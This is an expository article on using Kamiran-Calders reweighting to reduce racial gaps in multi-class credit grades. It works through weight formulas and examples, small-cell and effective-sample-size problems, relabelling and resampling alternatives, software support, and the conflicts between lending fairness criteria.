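# Reweighting to reduce racial bias in multi-class credit scoring, with and without data on race

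## Credit grades, racial gaps and the missing race field

Credit scoring uses data on past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay a loan. In the United States, average scores differ widely by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 719 for White people and 621 for Black people in 2020, on a scale from 300 to 850. A new model trained on data with such a gap will reproduce much of it, whether or not the gap is fair.

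Reweighting is a standard remedy in fair machine learning. Before training, the lender weights each past borrower so that some count for more than one person and others for less. It chooses the weights to make race and credit grade statistically independent, so that knowing a borrower's race no longer helps to predict the grade. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) sets out the method, spelled "reweighing", for two groups and two outcomes, but credit grades have more than two outcomes. Whether a lender should equalise grades across races depends on what produced the gap, and doing so depends on knowing which group each borrower belongs to.

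### From an application to a grade

Prosper (2025), a US online marketplace for unsecured personal loans, describes its scoring in a prospectus for investors. Prosper built its current models on borrowers from 2022 and 2023 and followed each of them for fifteen months after the application. The inputs come from the credit report and the application form, and include the number of credit inquiries in the last six months and the ratio of debt to income. The models combine many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to produce one number, the "probability of bad", which estimates the chance that the borrower defaults.

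Prosper converts that probability into a score from 1 to 11. It then uses this score and the applicant's general credit bureau score to look up the yearly loss on similar past loans in a grid. An applicant with a bureau score of 730 and a Prosper score of 8 starts with an estimated yearly loss of 5.99%, which would give her loan a B. If she wants five years to repay, Prosper adds 2.25 percentage points, and the resulting 8.24% gives it a C. Anyone with a bureau score under 600 cannot list a loan.

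The table gives each grade's loss band and its average interest rate on loans made in July 2026. The rates come from Prosper's monthly update (2026).

| Grade | Expected yearly loss | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AA | under 2% | 8.6% |
| A | 2% to under 4% | 11.5% |
| B | 4% to under 6% | 14.5% |
| C | 6% to under 9% | 19.7% |
| D | 9% to under 12% | 23.0% |
| E | 12% to under 15% | 28.7% |
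| HR (high risk) | 15% or more | no loans listed |

A lender that charges everyone the same rate has to refuse any applicant whose expected losses exceed what that rate can cover. If it sorts applicants into grades and charges each grade its own rate, it can lend to much riskier applicants. A model with more than two possible outcomes, such as these grades, is multi-class.

Grades can also lead to unfair treatment after approval, because they affect the interest rate. On a five-year loan of $15,000, the monthly payment is about $308 at the AA rate and $473 at the E rate, a difference of nearly $9,900 over the life of the loan. A lender could approve Black and White applicants in equal proportion and still charge them very different rates, which a check on approvals alone would miss.

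### What lenders train their models to predict

To train a model, a lender needs to label each past case with the answer the model should have given. Lenders and researchers have used past human decisions, grades from an earlier model, and actual repayment as labels.

*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable majority applicants. Between 2009 and 2015, an estimated 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applicants were rejected because of loan officers' discrimination. Algorithmic lenders showed no such difference in rejections. A model trained on the loan officers' decisions would repeat their bias, because training treats biased rejections as correct answers.

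A lender that changes its software, or a researcher who has only a public file of graded loans, may well use old grades as labels. These look more neutral, but a new model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce the old model's errors. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used credit score with their own machine learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model improved the standing of young, low-income and minority borrowers.

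Repayment is the outcome the lender wants to forecast, and the label includes no loan officer's opinion, but it still reflects the lender's own earlier choices. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* that lenders set a loan's amount, duration and interest rate, and that these terms can affect whether the borrower repays. For example, a borrower who belongs in AA but is mistakenly graded E owes $165 a month more than she should. If the extra cost causes her to default, the lender's records will show her as a bad risk, and the mistaken grade will look right.

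### The loans nobody made

A larger problem with using repayment as a label is that it can be observed only for people who got a loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) counts 390,644 applications in 2012 to LendingClub, another online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the loans, about 16%, ended in default. The other 337,277 applicants have no outcome, so the default rate across all applicants could have been anywhere from about 2%, if they had all repaid, to 89%, if they had all defaulted.

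More records of the same sort do not narrow that range. Mansouri narrows it by assuming a limit on how far refused applicants may differ from accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose half the accepted applicants of some type default, and the odds of default for refused applicants of that type are between half and twice as high. Between one third and two thirds of the refused applicants would then default. But the limit cannot be estimated from the loan file, so somebody has to choose it.

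Lenders try to address this gap with reject inference, in which they guess outcomes for refused applicants and add the guesses to the training data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test this unusually well because they had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. They found only modest potential for better scores. They also warn that a lender that tests its model on accepted applicants will overestimate the model's accuracy, because an earlier model picked those people as the least risky. Reweighting accepted borrowers does not solve this, because the training data still include only accepted borrowers, a limit that Kozodoi and colleagues note for a related weighting method.

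The same gap affects any fairness measure that relies on repayment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a disparity computed among accepted applicants leaves out any disparity among those refused. Approval rates avoid this problem because the lender knows its own decision on every application. The minority applicants whom loan officers wrongly refused between 2009 and 2015 have no repayment record on those loans, so a lender that switches its label from human decisions to repayment removes the biased refusals but also drops the applicants they harmed from its labeled data.

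### Unfair labels and unequal risk

Suppose that at each of two lenders, 60 of every 100 White borrowers and 40 of every 100 Black borrowers hold a top grade. At the first, 60 of every 100 Black borrowers deserved a top grade, but prejudiced staff marked some of them down. At the second, the grades match what borrowers went on to repay. The race and grade columns are identical in the two lenders' files.

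Weights that equalise the grades bring the prejudiced lender's data closer to the truth but distort the accurate lender's data, where the groups have different base rates (the share of a group that has a given outcome, such as default). In the accurate lender's case, the weights push the new model towards rating Black borrowers as safer than they are and White borrowers as riskier. A lender therefore has to find out which case it is in before using the weights, and it cannot tell from the race and grade columns.

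The best evidence on American borrowers points to large racial differences in recorded risk. Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had a recent delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report, most often for a phone, television, electricity or gas bill. Income and wealth accounted for at most 10 to 35% of the gaps between groups. These data are less selective than loan files, which cover only people who received loans. About 91% of Americans have a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race.

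The scores do not exaggerate the difference, either. Among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White people fell delinquent in the next four years. If the scores were unfairly low for Black borrowers, we would expect them to fall delinquent less often than White borrowers with the same score. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender, where Black borrowers defaulted more often at any given interest rate. Their evidence covers only prices, and they point out that a lender could refuse a random subset of minority applicants, price the remaining loans fairly, and still pass their test.

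The evidence on mortgage refusals is less settled. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data and found that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving one to two percentage points, and that risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of the remainder. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) analysed more than 30 million applications in public files and found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused after controls, and that at most 41% of the gap was explained. The results probably differ largely because the public files leave out credit scores, so I would put more weight on the smaller figure, though neither study rules out bias.

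A real difference in recorded risk between groups does not determine what is fair. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that cannot see whether an applicant's relatives would help with payments after a job loss. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, ethnicity predicts default, and using it would make the bank's forecasts more accurate. It would also be illegal, and would penalize applicants from groups where such help is less common even if their own families would have helped.

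The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If the labels are loan officers' biased decisions, reweighting corrects an error, and replacing the labels may too. If the labels are an old model's mistakes, a more accurate model is a more direct fix. If base rates differ between groups, reweighting moves credit from one group to another and reduces accuracy somewhat. Whether to do that is a policy choice that the lender can't settle with more data.

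### Why deleting race leaves the gap

The simplest approach is to leave out the race column. Kamiran and Calders tested this idea on four data sets, training a decision tree on each with the protected attribute (the characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination) and then again without it. They measured the gap as the share of the favoured group that gets the favourable prediction minus the share of the other group that does.

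After the deletion, the gap on German credit data fell from 11.09% to 9.32%. On US census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, it rose slightly, from 16.48% to 16.65%. The attribute was sex in the census test and age, split at 25, in the German data on 1,000 bank customers, so neither test used race. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) traces the choice of age split at 25 to earlier work by the same two researchers.

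The other two results differed widely. On Dutch census data, again with sex as the protected attribute, deletion cut the gap by about half, from 34.91% to 17.92%. Only one of the four datasets involved race. It covered 1,994 US communities, which Kamiran and Calders divided by the Black share of the population, and deletion reduced the gap there only from 40.14% to 38.07%.

Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which let lenders exclude Black applicants without asking anyone's race. The US census data, for example, has a family relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife", so deleting the sex field does very little to hide the sex of married people. In credit data, the overlap between race and the other fields is looser but still substantial. Average credit scores for Black and White people differ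 by almost 100 points, so any model that uses credit scores also takes in some information about race.

Lending systems that do not use race can still produce racial gaps. Bhutta and colleagues found that automated mortgage screening systems approve minority applicants less often, although the systems do not use race. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited did not use race either, but it set higher target returns on loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than on loans to others. Its target returns rise with estimated risk.

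A lender could also delete the correlated fields. Kamiran and Calders tried this on the census data, dropping the most correlated fields one after another, and both accuracy and the gap fell. A lender that did the same might end up dropping the credit score.

In reweighting, the lender uses race to prepare the training data, and the finished model can then score new applicants without it. The lender still needs to know the race of every past borrower in the file. Mortgage lenders have this information, but US law bars most other consumer lenders from collecting it. The platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues had only a race proxy, an estimate of each person's race based on surname and place of residence, which it made with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Most American lenders that offer personal loans, car loans or credit cards also have a grade for every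 past borrower but no record of race.

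## How the weights are computed for two outcomes and for many grades

A lender that has both race and grade on file can compute the weights by counting. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy introduced the method in a 2009 workshop paper, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, and Kamiran and Calders later gave the full account cited in most software.

### Expected share divided by observed share

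If race and grade were independent, the share of borrowers who belong to a given group and hold a given grade would equal the group's share of all borrowers times the grade's share. For example, if 20% of borrowers were Black and 45% of all borrowers held the top grade, then 9% of all borrowers would be Black and hold the top grade.

A cell is all the borrowers who share one group and one grade. The weight for a cell is the share that independence would produce, divided by the share that the file really contains:

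w(s, c) = P(S = s) × P(C = c) / P(S = s, C = c)

Here S is the group, C is the outcome or grade, and P is a share of the training data. A combination of S and C gets a weight above 1 if it contains fewer people than it would if S and C were independent, and a weight below 1 if it contains more.

Kamiran and Calders use an example of ten job applicants, with sex as the protected attribute. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women.

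| Cell | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Weighting changes the acceptance rate from 80% for men and 40% for women to 60% for both, without changing anyone's application or outcome. The method keeps the weighted number of acceptances at six, so accepted women can count for more only if accepted men count for less. The one rejected man then gets the largest weight, to make up for the weight the accepted men lose. Kamiran and Calders keep the total fixed because a bank may have only a limited number of loans to give.

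The formula has a second form that is easier to use by hand:

w(s, c) = P(C = c) / P(C = c | S = s)

This is the outcome's share among everyone, divided by its share within the group. For accepted women it is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5 again.

During training, each person's weight multiplies the penalty for predicting their outcome wrongly, so a mistake on the rejected man counts as much as two ordinary mistakes. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, notes that the method works with any model that accepts weights.

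### Any number of groups and grades

The formula works with any number of outcomes, so the grades don't need to be merged into two classes. With M groups and K grades, it gives M × K weights, one for each combination of group and grade. Five racial groups and the six grades in which Prosper lists loans would give 30 weights. For problems with more than two classes, Kamiran and Calders suggest treating one class as the desired one and merging the rest, but they admit that this loses the finer differences between classes.

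The weighted data have the properties the lender wants whatever M and K are. Let N be the number of borrowers in the file, G the number in one group, R the number with one grade, and X the number in the cell where the two meet. In these terms the weight is G × R / (N × X). There are X people in the cell, so their weights add up to G × R / N. The rest follows from that total, as long as no cell is empty:

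- Adding up a group's cells over all grades gives G, because the values of R sum to N. Each group keeps its size.
- Adding up a grade's cells over all groups gives R, because the values of G sum to N. Each grade keeps its share of the file.
- A cell's share of the weighted file is (G / N) × (R / N), the group's share times the grade's share. This is the definition of independence.
- The R people who hold a grade have weights that sum to R, so their average weight is 1. By the same argument, the average weight within each group is 1.

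If everyone in a cell has the same weight, and group sizes and grade shares stay fixed, only the formula's weights make race and grade independent, because independence requires the weights in each cell to total G × R / N.

Demographic parity requires each group to receive each decision at the same rate, and its definition often singles out one favourable outcome. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) defines a version for many classes in which each class must be equally likely for every group, with no class marked as favourable. The weighted training labels satisfy this condition exactly, but the proof covers only the data, so it does not guarantee that a model trained on them will satisfy it.

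### A worked example with three grades

In an example file of 1,000 borrowers, 800 are White and 200 are Black. There are three grades, and 45% of all borrowers have a high grade, 35% a middle grade and 20% a low grade.

| Cell | Borrowers | Share of group | Weight | Weighted count | Weighted share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, high | 400 | 50% | 0.9 | 360 | 45% |
| White, middle | 280 | 35% | 1 | 280 | 35% |
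| White, low | 120 | 15% | 1.33 | 160 | 20% |
| Black, high | 50 | 25% | 1.8 | 90 | 45% |
| Black, middle | 70 | 35% | 1 | 70 | 35% |
| Black, low | 80 | 40% | 0.5 | 40 | 20% |

After reweighting, both groups have the same distribution of grades. The middle grade was already equally common in both, so its weights are 1.

Suppose the lender's software handles only two outcomes, and the lender merges the high and middle grades into one class. White borrowers in the merged class get a weight of 0.94 and Black borrowers get 1.33. The next table shows what happens to the three original grades under these weights and under the weights from the other possible merger, which keeps the high grade separate and combines the other two.

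| Weights computed on | White: high / middle / low | Black: high / middle / low |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 50% / 35% / 15% | 25% / 35% / 40% |
| All three grades | 45% / 35% / 20% | 45% / 35% / 20% |
| "High or middle" and "low" | 47.1% / 32.9% / 20% | 33.3% / 46.7% / 20% |
| "High" and "middle or low" | 45% / 38.5% / 16.5% | 45% / 25.7% / 29.3% |

After the first merger, 80% of each group has a grade above low, so comparing the two merged classes would show no gap. But 47.1% of White borrowers and only 33.3% of Black borrowers have a high grade. The merger also produced a gap in the middle grade that was not in the raw data. If the lender charges the middle grade a higher rate, a model trained on these data would learn to approve the two groups about equally often but charge Black borrowers more.

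The second merger equalises the rate of high grades across races but leaves Black borrowers far more likely to have a low grade. If the lender refuses everyone with a low grade, Black borrowers will still be refused far more often.

A lender with two-class software can get the right weights for many grades by running the software once for each grade against all the others, each time keeping only the weights for borrowers who hold that grade. This works because the weight for a cell depends only on the group, the grade and the cell itself, not on how the other grades are divided. In the last row of the table, for example, the weights for the high grade are 0.9 and 1.8, the same as in the full calculation.

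*A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (2022) also splits a multi-class problem into two-class ones, but with a more elaborate method. The algorithm debiases each label separately over several rounds and combines the results, until the data set's bias is within a tolerance the user chooses. It allows more than two groups. A simpler baseline that also handles each label separately was competitive in most but not all tests.

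### Ordered grades, empty cells and small cells

The formula does not depend on the order of the grades. If a lender swapped the names of its best and worst grades, every borrower would keep the same weight. This does no harm if every cell has people in it, because the two groups then have identical shares of every grade in the weighted data. Any measure that depends on order, such as the average interest rate that goes with the grades, is also equal. Order matters when the lender cannot reach exact independence and has to decide which gaps to leave.

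Reweighting can only change how much existing borrowers count, so it fails where past exclusion left a group with no borrowers in a grade. For example, the 200 Black borrowers might include 100 with the middle grade, 100 with the low grade and none with the high grade, while the White borrowers stayed as they were. Computing a weight for Black borrowers with a high grade would then require dividing by zero. The others would get weights of 0.76 for the middle grade and 0.44 for the low grade, so together they would count as 120 people instead of 200. In the weighted data, 40% of White borrowers and no Black borrowers would have a high grade. The lender might reasonably give extra weight to Black borrowers with the middle grade, but the formula doesn't use the order of the grades.

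Small cells cause a less visible problem. Suppose the lender splits the high grade in the worked example and creates an "excellent" grade with 100 borrowers, of whom 98 are White and two are Black. Those two Black borrowers each get a weight of 10. If the lender had graded one of them high instead, the other's weight would nearly double, to 19.8. If it had graded one more Black borrower excellent, each of the three would get a weight of 6.7, about a third lower. The new model learns about Black borrowers in the excellent grade from only two people, and an error in either one's credit report is also multiplied by 10.

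Survey statisticians have a standard measure of what uneven weights cost, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

To derive the formula, suppose a lender estimates a group's average income from weighted data, and each borrower's income is equally noisy. The variance of the estimate is the variance of one income multiplied by the sum of the squared weights and divided by the square of the sum of the weights. With n equally weighted borrowers, it would be the variance of one income divided by n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. It is a rough guide for a trained model, which does more than take averages.

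For the 200 Black borrowers in the worked example, the weights sum to 200 and their squares sum to 252, so the effective sample size is 40,000 / 252, or about 159. For the 800 White borrowers, it is about 783. Weighting therefore reduces the effective sample size by about 21% for Black borrowers, who are already the smaller group, and by about 2% for White borrowers.

Within a group, each grade contributes a term equal to the square of its share among all borrowers divided by its share within the group. The group's effective sample size is its actual size divided by the sum of these terms. For the 200 Black borrowers, the sum is 0.81 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 1.26, so the effective size is 200 / 1.26, or about 159. A grade that is common overall but rare in the group adds a large term. After the lender splits one grade into two, the excellent grade alone adds 1.0, and the effective size of the Black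 sample falls from 159 to 102, even though the borrowers are the same.

A lender can limit the loss of effective sample size by capping the weights, but this gives up some parity. With a cap of 5, the two excellent Black borrowers would count as 10 people instead of 20, so about 5% of the weighted Black sample would have the top grade, compared with 10% of the White sample. Merging the excellent grade back into the high one restores the effective sample size but still leaves a gap inside the merged class. The lender has to choose between exact parity across many grades and stable estimates for the smaller group, and only a larger sample of that group would make the choice easier.

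### Relabelling and resampling

Kamiran and Calders compare reweighting with techniques that reach the same balance by changing the file. One of these is relabelling, which they call "massaging" and which changes some people's outcomes. In a file with two outcomes, the number of people to change in each group is the gap between the groups' rates, multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the size of the file. For the ten job applicants, this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

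To choose whose labels to change, they train a preliminary model that estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance. They then change the label of the rejected woman with the highest estimate, 40%, to accepted, and that of the accepted man with the lowest, 69%, to rejected. Both groups now have three acceptances out of five. Choosing people near the borderline limits the loss of accuracy.

In credit, relabelling may correct a mistake if the labels are loan officers' decisions. If the labels are repayment outcomes, relabelling means falsely recording that someone who defaulted repaid. Reweighting doesn't change any records.

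Relabelling also becomes ambiguous with more than two grades. In the three-grade example, the Black sample has 40 too many people with a low grade and 40 too few with a high one. The lender could move 40 people straight from low to high, or move 40 from low to middle and another 40 from middle to high. The second option changes twice as many labels, but each by only one grade. The formula for two outcomes gives no way to choose between them.

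Resampling copies some people and drops others until each cell has the size it would have if group and outcome were independent. Kamiran and Calders designed it for models that cannot take weights. Among the ten applicants, it copies one accepted woman and the rejected man, and drops one rejected woman and one accepted man. Uniform sampling picks these people at random, with replacement. Preferential sampling uses the preliminary model again to pick the people nearest the borderline. It drops the same man and woman whose outcomes relabelling would change.

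Uniform sampling matches the weights on average but discards information. A lender applying it to the three-grade example would draw 40 people, with replacement, from the 80 Black borrowers with a low grade, and on average about 48 of the 80 would never appear in the new file. Reweighting keeps all 80 at half weight. In Kamiran and Calders' own tests on US census data, preferential sampling and relabelling gave a better balance between accuracy and the remaining gap than uniform sampling and reweighting did.

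*Debiaser for Multiple Variables to enhance fairness in classification tasks* (D'Aloisio, D'Angelo et al., 2023) extends the sampling technique to several classes and several protected attributes. The program adds or removes records in each cell until the cell reaches its expected size. The added records can be copies or invented ones that blend existing records. Blending helps little in a cell of two borrowers, because every invented borrower would lie between the same two people.

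Studies name these techniques inconsistently. *The more the merrier* (2025), a credit scoring study, describes "reweighing" as resampling with replacement. Anyone comparing results across studies should check whether the researchers weighted the borrowers or resampled them.

### What the software supports

AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, contains two versions of reweighting. The older one accepts only data with two outcomes, compares one privileged group with one unprivileged group, and computes four weights. A lender can use it for several grades only by running it separately for each grade, as described above.

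The newer version follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, and its documentation describes one factor for each combination of group and class. It can also combine protected attributes, such as race and sex. Five racial groups, two sexes and six grades would give 60 cells, so small cells become a problem again. A copy of the code in Snyk's *How to use the aif360.sklearn.utils.check_groups function in aif360* skips empty cells and leaves their factors as "not a number". Users should check the factors before training, because the borrowers' weights look normal even when some cells are empty.

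AIF360 offers none of the sister techniques. AIF360's *Algorithms* page lists reweighing but neither relabelling nor the two forms of sampling.

*Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.preprocessing.reweighing*, from the AI governance company Holistic AI, handles any number of classes but only two groups, and uses the second form of the formula. According to RDocumentation, the R package fairmodels takes several groups but only the classes 0 and 1. Another R package, mlr3fairness, has both a weighting version and an oversampling version.

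The packages also differ when borrowers already have weights, for example because the lender oversampled some region. AIF360 counts borrowers by their existing weights and multiplies those weights by the new factor. Holistic AI's code counts each borrower once and replaces the old weights, so the earlier correction is lost.

### Weights from density estimates

Lenders such as Prosper set their grades by dividing up a finer number, the estimated yearly loss. A lender might want to remove the link between race and that number directly, without choosing cutoffs between grades. The ordinary formula cannot do this, because if every borrower has a different estimated loss, every occupied cell contains one person and the weight G × R / (N × X) reduces to G / N. In the example file, every White borrower would get a weight of 0.8 and every Black borrower 0.2, whatever their estimated loss, so the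 gap between the groups would not change.

*FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the counts with estimates of density, meaning how closely the data cluster around a given value. One version counts all the people within a fixed distance of each borrower. The other places a small bell curve on every data point and adds up the curves. The weight is again the group's density times the outcome's density, divided by their joint density. A borrower's weight therefore depends partly on borrowers with similar outcomes, whereas the ordinary formula ignores how close outcomes are.

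Xi and Yu argue that sorting outcomes into bins forces the user to choose the boundaries. Their method also requires the user to choose a setting, either the radius or the width of the bell curve, and they chose theirs by testing several values. If a lender numbered its grades 1 to 7 and used their radius of 0.5, only people with the same grade would count as neighbours, and the method would give the ordinary weights. A radius somewhat above 1 would pool adjacent grades, which would make the weights of small cells more stable but leave some of the gap in place.

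On two data sets with two outcomes, including the German credit data, the new method gave exactly the same results as ordinary reweighting when gender was the protected attribute. Its advantage is with continuous outcomes. Xi and Yu predicted the first-year grades of 22,407 law students and measured how much the predictions still depended on race among students with the same true grades. Their measure, a ratio that equals 1 when there is no such dependence, fell from 1.24 to 1.03 with the neighbour-counting version, while the squared error rose only from 0.073 to 0.074. The three rival methods reached 1.10 to 1.11, but none was designed for this criterion.

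Xi and Yu also prove that a model trained with their weights meets this criterion on its training data, assuming that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features whatever their race. The weighted share of people with features x, group a and outcome y is P(a) × P(y) × P(x | a, y). Under the assumption, the last term is P(x | y), so the expression becomes P(a) × P(x, y). The relation between features and outcome then no longer depends on race, so a model that fits the weighted data predicts from the features alone. Because the distribution of features does not differ by race among people with the same outcome, the distribution of predictions does not either.

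The assumption is doubtful in credit scoring because it requires Black and White borrowers with the same grade to have the same spread of incomes, debts and every other input. One borrower may get a C because of high debts and another because of a short credit history. If the usual reason differs by race, the proof does not apply.

### Weights from a search

The formula balances the training data, but a lender cares about the finished model. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, therefore search for weights with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. Each candidate is a list of weights, one per cell, initially drawn at random between 0 and 2. The algorithm trains a model with each candidate and scores the model on predictive performance and fairness. It then mixes the best lists, makes small random changes, and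 repeats. With 20 candidates over 50 generations, a run takes 1,000 rounds of scoring.

They compared the evolved weights with the formula's weights and with equal weights on eleven two-outcome data sets. For each method they collected the models with the best trade-offs between performance and fairness, and measured how wide and how good the range of these trade-offs was. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, evolved weights beat both alternatives on ten data sets. When they replaced demographic parity with a measure based on false negatives, which are people wrongly given the unfavourable prediction, evolved weights beat both alternatives on two.

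Across all the data sets together, the formula's weights did not differ significantly from equal weights, though they may still reduce racial gaps. The formula gives a single set of weights, so Saini and colleagues could vary only the random seed across its 1,000 models, while the search could try 1,000 different sets. Their measure is higher for methods that offer a wider choice of trade-offs, which favors the search.

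The search would be harder for credit grades. Two groups and six grades need twelve weights, compared with four for two groups and two outcomes, so the algorithm would probably need more candidates. The upper limit of 2 would also have to rise, since a small cell can need a weight of 10 to reach parity. Weights found by search would not guarantee that race and grade are independent in the training data, so the lender would have to rely on its tests of the finished model.

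## Fairness criteria in lending and why they conflict

Researchers judge a lender's fairness by several standards. One requires that the same proportion of each race receive each credit grade. Others require that error rates be equal across groups, or that a given score correspond to the same default rate in every group. When default rates differ between groups, a lender cannot meet all of these standards at once, so it has to choose who will be harmed by its errors.

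In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 10% of the 800 White applicants and 20% of the 200 Black applicants would default. The lender refuses 96 White and 48 Black applicants, and half of those refused in each group would have defaulted.

| Applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 672 | 136 |
| Would repay, refused | 48 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 32 | 16 |
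| Would default, refused | 48 | 24 |

### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate:

P(approved | Black) = P(approved | White)

The lender in the example approves 76% of Black and 88% of White applicants, so it fails. To pass without making more loans, it would have to approve about 19 more Black applicants and 19 fewer White ones. Some of the additional Black borrowers are good payers whom the lender had wrongly refused. Some White applicants lose loans they would have repaid, and the lender can expect more defaults. As Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, two equally creditworthy people may then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

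Parity is attractive mainly because a lender can check it from its own decisions, even without repayment records it trusts. The main objection is that a lender that predicted every default correctly would still fail the test. In the example, it would approve 90% of White applicants and 80% of Black applicants.

The disparate impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction:

P(approved | Black) / P(approved | White) = 76% / 88% = 0.86

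A common benchmark, taken from 1978 US guidelines on hiring, is that one group's approval rate should be at least four fifths of the other's. The lender in the example passes, although it refuses 24% of Black applicants and 12% of White applicants. A lender that approves nearly everyone will almost always pass, however unequal its refusal rates.

The ratio also doesn't account for chance. Hurlin and colleagues propose statistical tests instead of fixed cutoffs. For approval rates, their method reduces to the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if approval were independent of race. The value in the example is 18.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is very unlikely to explain the difference in approval rates. With the same rates among 100 applicants, the value would be 1.9, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

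A variant called conditional statistical parity compares only applicants with similar incomes, job tenure and credit histories. The lender is then not blamed for differences in recorded risk, but the criterion can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history, so an insurer that charges both the same price overcharges the women.

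### Equal chances for people who would repay

Equal opportunity looks only at good payers and requires the lender to approve them at the same rate in each group:

P(approved | would repay, Black) = P(approved | would repay, White)

In the example, the rates are 85% and 93.3%. This criterion helps the applicants who have the clearest grievance because they would have repaid but were refused. It also lets the lender refuse more people in the group that defaults more often.

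The lender cannot see who would repay. To approve 93.3% of the Black applicants who would repay, it has to find about 13 more good payers among the 48 Black applicants it refused. If it picked at random, it would also approve about 13 people who go on to default. It would then approve 73% of the Black applicants who would default, compared with 40% of the White ones.

Equalized odds rules out that result. It keeps the condition on good payers and adds one on defaulters:

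P(approved | would default, Black) = P(approved | would default, White)

In an earlier comparison of criteria for credit scoring, cited by Hurlin and colleagues, Kozodoi and colleagues recommended this one because it accounts for the different costs of misclassification between groups. It is harder for a lender to meet, because the lender must predict equally well for both groups. If the lender has poorer data on one group, the quickest way to comply may be to make worse decisions about the other, which helps nobody. The criterion also requires that people who cannot repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups, and borrowers may doubt the value of that.

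Both criteria rely on knowing who would repay, which a lender observes only for the people it approved. They also rely on unbiased labels. If prejudiced staff recorded some good payers as bad risks, those people are left out of the "would repay" group, and equal opportunity no longer protects them.

### Scores that mean the same for everyone

Calibration concerns the score itself. For every score s, borrowers in each group should default at the same rate:

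P(default | score = s, Black) = P(default | score = s, White)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version of calibration, in which the default rate at each score must equal the score itself in every group. Among people with an estimated risk of 10%, for example, 10% of each group should default. A calibrated lender charges people of equal estimated risk the same price, and its prices cover its losses in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if calibration fails, anyone who uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race.

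The usual reply is that calibration is easy to meet and guarantees little. In the example, scoring every White applicant at 10% and every Black applicant at 20% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ignore everything about each applicant except race. Hurlin and colleagues do not consider calibration a strict condition, because most machine learning models come close to meeting it whenever their other inputs can accurately predict the protected attribute.

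Predictive parity is a related criterion for a single cutoff. It requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted. The lender in the example meets it, since the share is 50% in both groups.

### Several grades

With several grades, demographic parity requires P(grade k | Black) = P(grade k | White) for every grade k. The disparate impact ratio also has a separate value for each grade. In the three-grade file used earlier to compute weights, the ratio is 0.5 for the high grade, 1 for the middle grade and 2.7 for the low grade. For the low grade, a ratio above 1 is bad for Black borrowers.

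Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, set out versions of the other criteria for any number of classes and groups. For equalized odds, the chance of receiving grade k must be the same in each group among people whose true grade is j, for every pair of grades:

P(assigned k | true j, Black) = P(assigned k | true j, White)

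Equal opportunity has no direct equivalent in multi-class scoring, because no single grade counts as the favourable one. Grazioso and colleagues replace it with two weaker forms of equalized odds. For each true grade, diagonal equality requires the model to be right equally often in each group, while off-diagonal equality requires each kind of mistake to be equally common across groups. Meeting the off-diagonal form exactly also guarantees the diagonal one, since the shares of correct and incorrect predictions for each true grade add up to 100%.

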